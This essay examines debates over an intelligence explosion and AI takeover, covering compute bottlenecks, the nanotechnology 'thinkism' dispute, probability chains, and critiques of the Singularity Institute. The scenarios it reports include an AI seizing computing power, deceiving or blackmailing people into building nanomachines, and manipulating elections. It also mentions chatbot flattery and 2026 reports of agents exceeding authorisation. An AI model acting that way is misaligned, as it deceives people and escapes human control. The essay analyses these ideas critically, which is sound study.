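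According to an Epoch data insight from September 2026, the best score has since risen by a fairly steady 14 points a year. Over roughly the same period, AI went from writing very little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it, and the companies bought far more computing power. Either the automation has not yet sped up much of what matters, or the research has become harder about as fast as the researchers became more productive, as happened with chips. The index doesn't show which. Its scale is also arbitrary, so a steady rise in the index might correspond to accelerating growth in some other measure of progress.

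Naam returned to the subject in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He pointed to OpenAI's tests of its models on real research tasks and read the results as flat. His 2014 prediction that a self-improving AI would not suddenly take off has held up well so far, but his claim that year that companies had little incentive to build such systems has not. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He and Naam can both be right, because recursive self-improvement can happen without speeding up, and the growth model gives much the same result at year 5 whatever the value of k.

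### Researchers without enough computers

Even if AI systems eventually take over all of the research, they will still need computers for their experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu asked how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it is a good substitute, a million AI researchers could get round the shortage by choosing their experiments more carefully, but otherwise most of them would be left waiting for computers.

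Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic economic model suggested that thinking and computing power are substitutes. When they accounted for the fact that experiments on a leading AI model need more computing power every year, the same data suggested the opposite. The data cover only four companies and ten years, so it isn't surprising that the answer depends on the economic model. The second version seems closer to how the companies work, because some improvements show their full value only at large scale, but neither version has been tested against a case where a company added a million researchers and no chips.

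Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to combine these considerations in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their main parameter is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. It is the inverse of Naam's power p, so anything above 1 means acceleration. They used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In the growth model, that puts k at about 1.2, with a range from −0.5 to 1.7. The range includes both Naam's square law, which corresponds to 0.5 doublings, and something close to Yudkowsky's explosion.

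Davidson and Houlden estimated that if AI took over all AI research, there would be about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of progress happening in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten. These estimates come from judgements fed through a model, so the exact figures are not reliable. But even people who take the explosion seriously now tend to describe something slower than the takeoff of hours or days that Hanson and Naam were arguing against. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, another 2025 report from the institute where Davidson works, is about a century of technological progress happening in a few years. People would have time to see that happening, but governments might not have time to do much about it.

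## Could a superintelligence reach nanotechnology by thinking?

It takes years to build a chip factory, but many people who feared an intelligence explosion expected the AI to transform the world in days. It would design molecular machines, and the machines would build everything else. The Singularity Institute described how this might happen in an essay that Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, quotes in *Thinkism* (2008). The scenario goes like this:

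1. An AI more intelligent than any person takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours.
2. In a few more hours it solves the protein folding problem for artificial proteins, so it can design proteins with the shapes it needs.
3. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make proteins for customers.
4. Two days later a courier delivers the proteins. Once mixed, they assemble themselves into a tiny device controlled by sound.
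5. The device builds more advanced nanotechnology.

In a version Yudkowsky published the same year, the AI pays, blackmails or fools someone into mixing the proteins. The plan takes about three days, mainly because nothing fails. The AI designs a kind of machine nobody has built before and orders the parts, and the machine works the first time.

### Kelly's objection and a reply

Kelly thought that a machine more intelligent than people could well exist by 2045, or long before, but that "not much" would happen the day after it appeared. The Singularity Institute's essay had said that even people could probably solve the remaining difficulties given hundreds of years to think. Kelly called this "thinkism", the belief that a sufficiently intelligent mind can solve any problem by thinking about it.

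His main example was ageing. Nobody could work out how cells age by reading every published paper, he argued, because the papers don't contain enough data. Researchers would have to do more experiments, and experiments on cells take days, months or years, however fast the researchers think. Physicists a thousand times more intelligent than today's would still need a particle collider. An AI could simulate a cell at high speed, but it would have to check the simulation against a real cell, whose processes run at their normal speed.

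This is a strong objection to the three-day scenario, but it doesn't justify Kelly's advice that "you can relax", because he also hoped AI would speed up discovery significantly. A reader who was 30 in 2008 will be 67 in 2045, and could live to see enormous changes even if each one takes a few years of experiments.

*Think Twice* (2013), a blog post written in reply, accepts that an AI would need experiments but argues that it could choose them better and run them faster, on a smaller scale and many at a time. Drug researchers already had a robotic system that tested 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. A superintelligence might also learn as much from ten experiments as people learn from a thousand.

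The author gave two kinds of evidence that people make poor use of the data they have. One is that ancient civilisations had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but as far as anyone knows nobody flew one until 1783. This example is less helpful than it looks, because the Montgolfier brothers also ran tests, starting with small models and then sending up a sheep, a duck and a cockerel before they risked a person.

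In one study, about half the people recognised Napoleon from a picture of only 42 pixels, because they had seen better pictures of him before. You can learn a lot from a little new data when you already know what you are looking for, but nobody has seen a working assembler.

Running experiments in parallel would help. If a project needs 1,000 experiments that take two weeks each, and none depends on another, a thousand robots can finish it in two weeks. But if the experiments fall into 50 rounds, each planned from the results of the last, the project takes nearly two years no matter how many robots there are. *Think Twice* describes a hypothetical mind ten million times as fast as ours. Each two-week round would feel to it like about 380,000 years, which is plenty of time to plan the next round, but its speed wouldn't make cells grow faster.

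In the LessWrong discussion of *Think Twice*, one reader took "superintelligence" to mean something intelligent enough to do more or less whatever it wants "by sheer thinkism". Another replied that this was the standard meaning on the site. Under that definition, Kelly is wrong whatever the facts of chemistry. The question becomes whether anyone could build such a superintelligence, and an AI that is much better than people at research might not qualify.

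### A materials scientist objects

In June 2013 a doctoral student in computational materials science, posting on LessWrong as leplen, asked the site's readers to stop putting nanotechnology in their AI scenarios. The post was titled *For FAI*, where FAI stands for "friendly AI", meaning AI that is safe for people. Leplen took seeing the physics "swept under the rug" as a strong sign of crackpot thinking.

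leplen didn't doubt that clever new arrangements of atoms were possible, but did doubt that intelligence was all anyone lacked for making an assembler from a few bottles of ordinary chemicals. That seemed like trying to make a chosen lego model by "shaking a large bin of lego in a particular way while blindfolded".

In the post, leplen also objected to using the scenario to persuade people. Adding nanotechnology makes the story feel more real but less probable, since two things now have to happen. It also makes the argument less credible, because a physicist who reads that a clever computer leads straight to nanobots may dismiss the whole subject as science fiction. And leplen thought the detail was unnecessary, because an AI could take control by manipulating people, rigging elections and planning better than its opponents.

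Yudkowsky answered that *Nanosystems* already covered the physics in detail. Some readers backed him and told leplen to find specific mistakes in the book. That was a fair demand if leplen wanted to show that Drexler's machines couldn't work. But the book is mostly about what finished machines could do, and it can't show that an AI would build the first one correctly without testing it. One reader, who had tried to make a career in the field, thought Drexler was right about the physics but that Yudkowsky went well beyond him in claiming how easily an AI could develop the technology.

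leplen made at least one weak objection in the same thread. Sound at the top of the range of human hearing has a wavelength of about 7.5 centimetres in water, and leplen asked how anyone could use it to control something far smaller. But a detector can be much smaller than the wave it detects, as an eardrum is, and every device in the beaker could follow the same instructions.

### Why chemistry is hard to calculate

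About a week later leplen posted a longer technical case. Its criticism of Drexler's machines was based on *Engines of Creation*. After readers objected, leplen bought *Nanosystems* as well. The argument about computing doesn't depend on either book.

Quantum mechanics describes how electrons form bonds, and physicists have known its basic equation, Schrödinger's, since 1926. They can solve it exactly for a hydrogen atom, which has one electron. When there are more electrons, each one repels the others, so physicists have to work out their likely positions together.

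If a computer divides space into ten steps in each of three directions, it needs 1,000 numbers to describe one electron. For two electrons it needs a number for every combination of positions, which makes a million. The six electrons of a single carbon atom need 10¹⁸ numbers, and the twelve in a pair of carbon atoms need 10³⁶, which is more than any conceivable computer could store.

Chemists therefore use approximations. The method they usually treat as the gold standard is called coupled cluster, and in its standard form its cost grows as the seventh power of the size of the system. Doubling the system multiplies the work by 2⁷, or 128. Density functional theory, a cheaper and less accurate method, usually grows as the third power, so doubling the system multiplies the work by 8. If a calculation on 10 atoms takes an hour with either method, larger ones take:

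| Atoms | Third power | Seventh power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 hours | About 5 days |
| 40 | Nearly 3 days | Nearly 2 years |
| 80 | About 3 weeks | About 240 years |

Faster computers help surprisingly little. A machine a million times as fast could handle 100 times as many atoms with the method that needs less computation, but only about seven times as many with the more accurate one.

leplen's main point was that chemists learn which approximations to trust by comparing them with experiments. An AI that wants nanotechnology in order to gain power over the physical world presumably doesn't have its own laboratory yet, so it can't make the comparison.

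### Which replies save the scenario?

One reader replied that nobody needs an exact solution, because a numerical approximation can be accurate enough. The same year, Christoph Riplinger, Frank Neese and colleagues ran a coupled-cluster calculation on an entire small protein of 644 atoms, which supports the reader's point. They avoided most of the work by using the fact that distant electrons barely affect one another. So computing time doesn't have to grow as the seventh power of the molecule's size. But their method works best on molecules whose bonds stay intact, and an assembler has to break and form bonds.

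Another reader suggested that an AI could do without the experiments by running an exact method on a few small systems and seeing which fast method gives the same answers. This could work even if the exact method were far too slow for designing anything. leplen called this a good point. The reader's example was an exact solution for bodies moving under gravity, which doesn't carry over to electrons, but chemists do check fast methods against slow ones in this way. However, an approximation that works for a few atoms may fail for a large surface, where the slow method can't check it.

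A reader passed on Drexler's own answer from *Radical Abundance*, which is that engineers don't have to model every possible machine because they can choose designs they know how to model and leave a margin for error. As with his other calculations, the margin doesn't help if a reaction makes the wrong product.

These three replies defend the claim that calculation could be enough. Most of the others give it up, even when their authors still think AI is very dangerous:

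| Reply to Kelly or leplen | Does it concede that thinking isn't enough? |
|---|---|
| Approximate calculations are accurate enough | No |
| Slow calculations can check fast ones | No |
| Engineers need to model only some designs | No |
| An AI could do experiments faster and choose them better | Yes |
| Engineers can build a part, measure it and adjust the design | Yes |
| Natural selection made molecular machines without intelligence | In effect, because it used billions of years of trial and error |
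| Nanotechnology is only one example of a powerful technology | It doesn't say, because it no longer needs nanotechnology |
| An AI could gain power by manipulating people | It doesn't say, for the same reason |

leplen already believed the last reply, and it is a good reason to worry about AI. But it doesn't save the timetable. Nanotechnology was in the story partly because it let the AI act before anyone could respond, while rigging elections and winning people over takes months or years. Someone who falls back on those methods has kept the danger but given up most of the speed.

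### The argument ten years later

Yudkowsky was still using the scenario in 2022, as a lower limit on what a superintelligence could do. In this version the machines were "diamondoid bacteria", which would copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world and enter people's bloodstreams. He seems to have coined the phrase. In 2023 titotal, a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, looked at how far research on such machines had got.

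titotal's review contains a good example of what leplen had warned about. In an early simulation, Freitas, Merkle and two colleagues tested their tool for placing carbon pairs on diamond. The version containing germanium failed in four runs out of five, and the version containing silicon failed every time. A later, more advanced simulation found that the germanium tool always worked. titotal was suspicious of the later result, but the researchers couldn't settle the matter without an experiment, and the experiment ran into a different problem. Moriarty's group gave up on diamond after ten months because its surface was so hard to image.

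titotal expected nanofactories to take at least another 60 years at the current rate of progress, if they were possible at all. titotal was wrong to call the research "fairly dead", since the Ottawa firm was still working on it. But the firm made its progress by building tools and testing them.

In another LessWrong thread, the head of a molecular nanotechnology company said that the available simulations were not nearly accurate enough for diamond. He expected the work to take years in a laboratory, whether a person or a machine did it. A critic asked him to imagine 10,000 of the smartest scientists and engineers with perfect memories, a billion years to think and 10³⁰ computer operations, but no interesting experiments. The critic thought they might have a 40 percent chance of designing working nanotechnology. The company's head said they had no chance, and compared the task to guessing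 how many fingers he was holding up behind his back, which nobody can work out by thinking for longer.

The comparison is only partly fair. The laws of quantum mechanics determine how a molecule reacts, whereas nothing the scientists know determines the number of fingers. With unlimited computing power, the scientists could calculate the reaction, but 10³⁰ operations, which would take a computer that does 10¹⁸ a second about 30,000 years, isn't unlimited. Other facts are like the number of fingers. An AI couldn't deduce from any theory which impurity is in a bottle, what state a particular surface is in, or whether a supplier sent the right protein, so it would have to look.

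### Fewer experiments, but not none

The size of the calculations is now much less of a problem. In 2025 Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released the results of more than 100 million density functional calculations, which took about six billion hours of processor time. A neural network trained on such results can predict the forces on each atom directly, about 10,000 times as fast as the original method. Researchers can now simulate far bigger systems than leplen could in 2013.

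A network that learns from approximate calculations also learns their errors, and it may do badly on arrangements of atoms that were rare in its training data. Bowen Deng and colleagues reported in npj Computational Materials in 2025 that three widely used networks consistently underestimated energies and forces at surfaces and around defects. The networks' training data mostly contained atoms near their resting positions. Once the researchers knew about the error, they could correct much of it with a small amount of extra calculated data and no laboratory work.

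Microsoft researchers worked on the accuracy of density functional theory, which needs a formula for how electrons affect one another. Nobody knows the exact formula, and leplen had suggested that even an AI might have a hard time finding it. In 2025 the team trained a neural network called Skala to supply an approximate formula, using results from slower and more accurate calculations. This was very close to what leplen's reader had proposed. Skala's typical error in the energy needed to pull a small molecule apart into atoms was below 0.043 electronvolts, a standard that chemists call chemical accuracy.

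Calculation still wouldn't settle every question about an assembler. In the Ottawa firm's calculations, the bond meant to break and the one meant to hold differed in strength by only 0.061 electronvolts. If each calculated strength were off by 0.043 electronvolts, and both errors narrowed the gap, the order would be reversed. A bond breaking at a surface is also usually harder to calculate than a small molecule.

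Protein design has moved furthest towards the Singularity Institute's scenario. One of leplen's readers argued in 2013 that an AI needn't predict how every protein folds, because it could use only those whose folding it could predict, much as programmers avoid writing code they can't follow. Protein designers now do something similar. AlphaFold also weakens Kelly's claim that no intelligence could make such discoveries from existing data, although it had to learn from decades of experimental results.

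New protein designs work much more often than they used to. In 2025 Chai Discovery reported designing antibodies for 52 targets and testing at most 20 for each. About 16 percent of the designs stuck to their target, which the company said was more than 100 times the rate of earlier computational methods. But it found no working antibody for half of the targets. And an antibody only has to stick to its target, while the proteins in the scenario have to form a machine that follows instructions.

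An AI could order 20 versions of every part to improve its chances. Someone would then have to test them to find out which ones worked, so the AI would be doing experiments after all.

Automated laboratories can do a lot of that testing. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory, which tried more than 36,000 mixtures for making protein outside living cells. The best mixture cut production costs by 40 percent. *Think Twice* discusses this kind of research. The experiment also answers leplen's point that an AI wouldn't have its own laboratory, since an AI could send instructions to somebody else's. But GPT-5 needed six rounds of experiments to improve a process that biologists already understood quite well.

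Software interprets experimental results less reliably than robots mix ingredients. In 2023 a robotic laboratory at Berkeley reported making 41 of 58 new materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues argued that it hadn't made any new materials, and attributed the mistaken claim partly to software that had misread the X-ray measurements. An AI that planned its next experiments from such results would be relying on errors.

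Kelly was right that an AI would have to experiment, though it may need far fewer experiments than he expected and could run most of them at once. titotal thought people would have a good chance of detecting and stopping an AI that tried to build nanomachines, if they looked. Laboratory work leaves records of orders, deliveries and equipment. But if a company has already put its AI in charge of a robotic laboratory, those records may look just like those of ordinary research.

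## How likely is the whole chain of events?

leplen had complained that adding nanotechnology to a story about AI makes it less probable. The rest of the story has the same problem. People have to build a human-level AI, it has to become far more intelligent than they are, and this has to change the world. Someone who finds each step fairly likely may still find the whole story unlikely.

### Nielsen's three steps

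The physicist Michael Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, put numbers on this. He took three events from a 1993 essay by Vinge:

- **A:** Within 100 years, people build computers at least as intelligent as humans.
- **B:** Those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, until they are far more intelligent than people.
- **C:** This transforms the world so much that nobody would recognise it.

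The probability of the singularity is then:

p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given A and B)

Here "p(B given A)" means the probability of B if A has already happened. The formula is always correct as long as C can't happen without B, and B can't happen without A. Nielsen didn't argue for exact values. He gave ranges that he thought a reasonable person could defend:

| Position | A | B given A | C given A and B | All three |
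|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step at 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 (0.1 percent) |
| Nielsen's lowest | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.002 (0.2 percent) |
| Nielsen's moderate sceptic | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.012 (about 1 percent) |
| Nielsen's moderate enthusiast | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.512 (about 50 percent) |
| Nielsen's highest | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 (about 73 percent) |

Nielsen left out more extreme probabilities because people tend to be overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 percent of the time. He argued that someone would need a deep insight into how thought works, which nobody had, to give human-level AI a 1 percent chance, and that a figure of 99 percent would ignore the chance of an unknown obstacle or a collapse of civilisation.

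Two moderate people can therefore give probabilities for the whole chain that differ more than fortyfold, even if both make reasonable estimates for every step. Nielsen's lowest overall probability, one in 500, is still high for an event of this size.

One of Nielsen's readers suggested adding a step in which the machines would have to care about the physical world and not disappear into virtual worlds of their own. Nielsen replied that this wouldn't change the total, because his figure for C already covered it. The reader answered that under Nielsen's approach the new step would get its own range of 0.2 to 0.9, so the combined probability of the two steps would range from 0.04 to 0.81.

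Nielsen was right about the mathematics, but so was the reader about how people use it. If you give a step a probability of 0.5 and then split it into two equally likely parts, each part needs a probability of about 0.71 to keep the total the same. People rarely make this correction. A sceptic who divides a story into 20 steps and gives each one a generous 0.8 ends up with a probability of about 1 percent for the whole story.

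It is also a mistake to treat related doubts as separate. Suppose a chain has three steps, and you can't decide between a sceptic who gives each step a 10 percent chance and an enthusiast who gives each step 90 percent. Averaging their estimates at each step gives 50 percent per step, or 12.5 percent for the whole chain. But if one of them is right about all three steps, averaging their totals of 0.1 percent and 72.9 percent gives the right figure, 36.5 percent. The arrival of human-level AI would be evidence for the enthusiast, so it should also raise your estimates for the later steps.

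### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Nielsen's event C could be wonderful or terrible. The Singularity Institute's supporters often claimed, more specifically, that an AI built without special precautions would almost certainly wipe out humanity. The Institute had helped to fund Ben Goertzel's OpenCog project in 2008, and he had held the title of director of research there. Some of its supporters then began telling him on his blog that he would kill everyone if his project succeeded.

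He responded with a blog post, Goertzel (2010), *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The "Scary Idea" was that building advanced AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. Goertzel couldn't find a clear argument for this anywhere, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. So he put one together himself from conversations and online posts. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, or IEET, republished the post in full. Its premises, and his answers, were:

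| Premise | Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people | Reasonably plausible, but great intelligence might bring some concern for other beings |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could still turn out badly | Doubtful, because human values have already changed a lot and take many forms |
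| A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level, and people could hardly stop it | Possible, but very unlikely before an AI has obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person |
| A hard takeoff would very probably end badly unless the AI was provably friendly at the start | Nobody knows, and experiments with early systems would help to find out |

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion more or less followed from the premises and that AI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but he saw a big difference between showing that this was possible and showing that it was likely. He doubted that anyone could prove a practical AI safe, since the proof would need a precise definition of "friendly" and a correct theory of physics. He wanted to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and study how they behaved before deciding what to do next.

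On LessWrong, one of the post's defenders argued that a very intelligent AI would cooperate with people because it would gain more from trading with them indefinitely than from destroying them. A related principle in economics, comparative advantage, says that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade, because time spent on one task is time lost for another. Other readers replied that the principle doesn't hold if the AI can turn its trading partner into something more useful. They were right about the economics, but they were assuming an AI powerful enough to do that, and Goertzel's critics still had to show that such an AI was likely.

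The argument resumed in the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Goertzel described a class at Rutgers University where Anna Salamon of the Institute had told students that a superhuman AI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds. He replied that nobody was planning to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AI a roughly human-like design and friendly-looking goals, and raise it among people. By his account, she then said that the risk was above zero and it was better to be safe than sorry.

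"Almost sure" is a much stronger claim than "above zero". Goertzel said he had argued about the same thing with several other people from the Institute. He asked the Institute to give up the Scary Idea, argue for it properly, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser, who had become the Institute's executive director, acknowledged that the view was common there and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to write one for whatever view he ended up holding.

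This honest answer meant that Goertzel had been right to complain, but not that the risk was small. Goertzel had no rigorous argument for his own optimism either. He thought an intelligent system would probably drift away from a goal such as turning all matter into images of Mickey Mouse, because the goal was out of harmony with "the Cosmos", but he admitted that he couldn't yet make this precise.

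### Kruel asks for the data

Two months before Goertzel's post, Alexander Kruel, a German member of LessWrong who wrote as XiXiDu, had asked the Institute for evidence in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (Kruel 2010; SIAI stands for the Institute's full name, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence). He could follow much of the reasoning but had no way of judging the probabilities in it, and asked what data they came from. He pointed out that a set of beliefs can be perfectly consistent and still be fiction, and called this one a "castle in the air".

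Yudkowsky first took the post as an attack and told Kruel that he hadn't read enough to judge. He apologised after learning that Kruel was one of the Institute's donors. He mainly replied that an intelligence explosion was the conclusion of many "disjunctive" lines of reasoning, meaning that any one of them would be enough. He also said that most of the Institute's predictions were "antipredictions", which sound bold but mean only that the future will probably fall outside a narrow range of possibilities. For example, one commenter on *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* wrote that the human mind is one particular design running on one kind of hardware, so it would be an amazing coincidence if nothing could be much more intelligent.

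That is a good argument that machines could overtake people, but a much weaker one that they would be hostile, because engineers deliberately aim for the small target, as Goertzel had said about random minds. It also gave Kruel no data. In 2010 nobody had measured how much AI could speed up AI research, so the probabilities were mostly judgements.

Kruel also wondered why people such as Vinge, Hanson and Kurzweil weren't doing everything they could to warn the public. A commenter pointed out that Vinge's 1993 essay had listed human extinction as a possible result. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers. The Institute's worry is therefore no longer unusual among experts, though their signatures aren't the kind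 of evidence Kruel was asking for.

### When to multiply and when to add

The probability of the whole chain can depend heavily on whether the argument is "conjunctive" or "disjunctive". An argument is conjunctive if every step has to happen, in which case you multiply the probabilities. It is disjunctive if any one of several alternatives is enough. If no two alternatives can happen together, you add their probabilities. If some can, adding would count the overlap twice, so it is easier to calculate the chance that they all fail and subtract it from one.

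Suppose there are three independent routes to human-level AI: writing it from scratch, copying a brain and imitating evolution. If each has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66 percent.

Now suppose human-level AI has a 30 percent chance of leading to an intelligence explosion, and an explosion has a 30 percent chance of ending in disaster. The total chance of disaster is 0.66 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 6 percent. With only one route to human-level AI, it would be 2.7 percent. But no number of extra routes could raise it above 9 percent, because the explosion and the disaster would still both have to happen.

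So anyone defending a higher figure also needs alternatives to the later steps. Without an explosion, people might still lose control gradually, or a government might use AI to seize power. If there is a 10 percent chance of either happening, that adds 0.66 × 0.7 × 0.1, or 4.6 percent, bringing the total to about 10.5 percent. The two figures can simply be added because one covers cases with an explosion and the other covers cases without one.

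Another commenter on Kruel's post made this argument without numbers. He wrote that a future nobody has deliberately made friendly can drift away from what people value, whether the change is sudden or takes a thousand years. This answers many doubts about dates and takeoff speed, but a slow change would give people more chances to correct it.

Muehlhauser told Goertzel that many paths converge on an intelligence explosion, but a single obstacle, such as a major war or a shortage of computer chips, could block all three routes to human-level AI. If the routes always succeed or fail together, having three is no better than having one, and the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 66 percent back to 30. The Institute's supporters were right that a critic can't just multiply every doubt together, but they still had to show that their alternatives were independent.

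### Karnofsky's critique

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, wrote the most detailed criticism of the Institute after people had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued that the Institute's scenario was much more "conjunctive" than it looked, meaning that it depended on more separate claims all being true.

The Institute wanted to develop a theory of how to give an AI goals that were safe for people. Karnofsky thought the theory would be useful only if AI jumped suddenly from specialised programs to general superintelligence, and if the theory still applied to the superintelligence that resulted. He thought specialised programs might first change the world so much that any earlier theory would be useless. He compared the work to designing Facebook before the internet existed, and thought it more than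 90 percent likely that the Institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

This was mainly a criticism of the charity's work, and it has much less bearing on whether AI is dangerous. On one point Karnofsky was more pessimistic than the Institute. Even if it built a superintelligence with a formal safety argument, checked by 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people, he put the chance of disaster above 90 percent, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. In cryptography, for example, researchers have often published proofs of security that turned out to be wrong or to prove the wrong thing.

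### AI as a tool

Karnofsky's alternative was to build AI that advises people but doesn't act. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. He described a "tool" and an "agent" as programs that begin in the same way:

1. Both calculate which action would do most to increase some quantity, using a fixed set of data.
2. The tool then shows the user this action, its likely effects and some alternatives. The agent carries the action out.

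If programmers can separate these steps, they can decide what the program does with its answer. Karnofsky argued that a tool would have no reason to trick anyone, because it wouldn't be programmed to bring anything about. It might give a wrong answer, but people could check its reasoning and test its suggestions. They could even use it to work out how to build a safe agent. He complained that the Institute had simply assumed that advanced AI would be an agent.

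Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, answered that tool AI sounds simple only when described in English. A program can't examine every possible action, so its answer depends on how it searches. People also can't check every answer. If the program recommends a DNA sequence that makes a cancer-curing protein, they may have to trust its prediction that the protein will work. And if its makers reward it for giving answers that people understand or like, it may learn to influence them.

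He borrowed an example from a LessWrong reader. A sick man asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

This is a fair objection to a program that chooses its words for their effect on the user, but the tool Karnofsky described isn't supposed to do that. But companies do train chatbots partly on how users react, and this can make a chatbot a bad influence on people even if it doesn't act in the world. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had begun to flatter people and agree with almost anything. The company said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

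Yudkowsky also disputed that most software gives advice. A car adjusts its fuel mix without input from the driver, and trading programs buy and sell shares far too fast for anyone to approve each order. Asking a person takes time, so programmers mainly have software do it where the person can still contribute something.

Karnofsky was right that a very capable AI could begin as a tool. ChatGPT only answered questions when OpenAI released it in 2022. But it is just as easy to turn a tool into an agent as the reverse. About two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a programmer published Auto-GPT, which prompted the model for the next step towards a goal, carried it out and returned the result to the model. Companies now sell their own agents, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their systems had acted beyond what people had authorised. Many programming agents request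 approval before they run a command, but they usually have a setting that turns this off.

Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He argued that anyone so reckless would also ignore the Institute's theory, so the world would need security measures to stop them. The companies selling agents spend money on safety, but they rely mostly on training and testing, which is closer to the experimental approach Karnofsky and Goertzel wanted than to a proof.

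### Acting on a small probability

Some of the Institute's supporters told Karnofsky that so much was at stake that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. They were relying on expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability.

If there is a 0.2 percent chance that AI will kill all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 16 million. A $10 million project that reduced the risk by a thousandth, from 0.2 to 0.1998 percent, would save 16,000 lives on average, at $625 each. GiveWell's best charities need roughly $5,000 to save a life. But if the project reduced the risk by only a hundred-thousandth, each life would cost $62,500. Nobody can measure such a small difference in risk, so a donor can't use this calculation to decide between the project and GiveWell's charities.

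The chance of the disaster and the chance that a particular donation prevents it are therefore separate questions. A risk of 0.2 percent is worth taking seriously, and people insure their houses against fires that are about as unlikely in a given year. The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues put the danger higher, giving a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad long-term outcome such as human extinction. Neither figure shows that a given charity can do anything about the risk.

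Karnofsky called the supporters' argument a form of "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens to use magic to kill a vast number of people unless you hand over some money. However little you believe him, he can always name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile. Most people think this reasoning is flawed, but they disagree about how.

In a 2011 essay, Karnofsky suggested that a rough estimate should count for less the further it is from normal. Suppose a typical charity does 1 unit of good per dollar, and charities usually differ from this by about 10 units. Someone estimates that one charity does 1,000 units, but the estimate could easily be wrong by 1,000. If both the charities and the errors follow bell curves, the best guess is about 1.1 units. This is a good warning against trusting huge but uncertain numbers. However, the result depends on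 assuming a bell curve for charities, which makes one that does 1,000 units practically impossible. If a few charities are hundreds of times better than the rest, the estimate deserves more weight.

Yudkowsky also rejected the argument from tiny probabilities. He had advised Kruel to discount each benefit by its probability and give to whichever charity came out best, but he didn't think the probability in the Institute's case was tiny. Karnofsky thought the Institute's arguments were weak and that it had little to show for its work. The Institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, out of a budget of $541,080.

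An even more basic difficulty was that a charity trying to prevent the end of life might bring it about. A reader raised this in the comments under a blog post by GiveWell (2010), and another replied that donors don't have to be certain, as long as they can expect the risk to fall. Karnofsky expected that if the Institute's work affected the risk at all, it would increase it. There is some support for his worry, because the Institute's warnings may have helped start the race it feared. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to speed up human-level AI, by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind find money.

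### How the two critics' views changed

Karnofsky changed his mind about how much the danger mattered. In *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014), he still preferred to think about global catastrophes in general rather than human extinction. But in 2016 he listed AI among three important subjects on which his views had changed. By then he was running Open Philanthropy, which gave the renamed Institute $500,000 that year. In 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI, whose board Karnofsky joined. He went to work for Anthropic in 2025.

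Goertzel's views changed much less. He told Muehlhauser in 2012 that his post still reflected his basic opinion. In 2017 he founded SingularityNET, a project to develop AI that no single company controls. When Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, Goertzel wrote a rebuttal. He still thought that how people build and raise an AI would shape its values.

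## Does the movement's resemblance to religion count against its predictions?

Goertzel and Karnofsky had asked the Singularity Institute for better arguments. Other critics focused on the believers, and distrusted their predictions because the group had a lot in common with a religion. Its members expected a superior being to arrive soon and bring either eternal life or the end of the world.

### Carrico's "superlative" futurism

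Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at Berkeley, developed this criticism on his blog, Amor Mundi. He thought the promises of what he called superintelligence, superlongevity and superabundance got much of their appeal from old descriptions of God as all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good.

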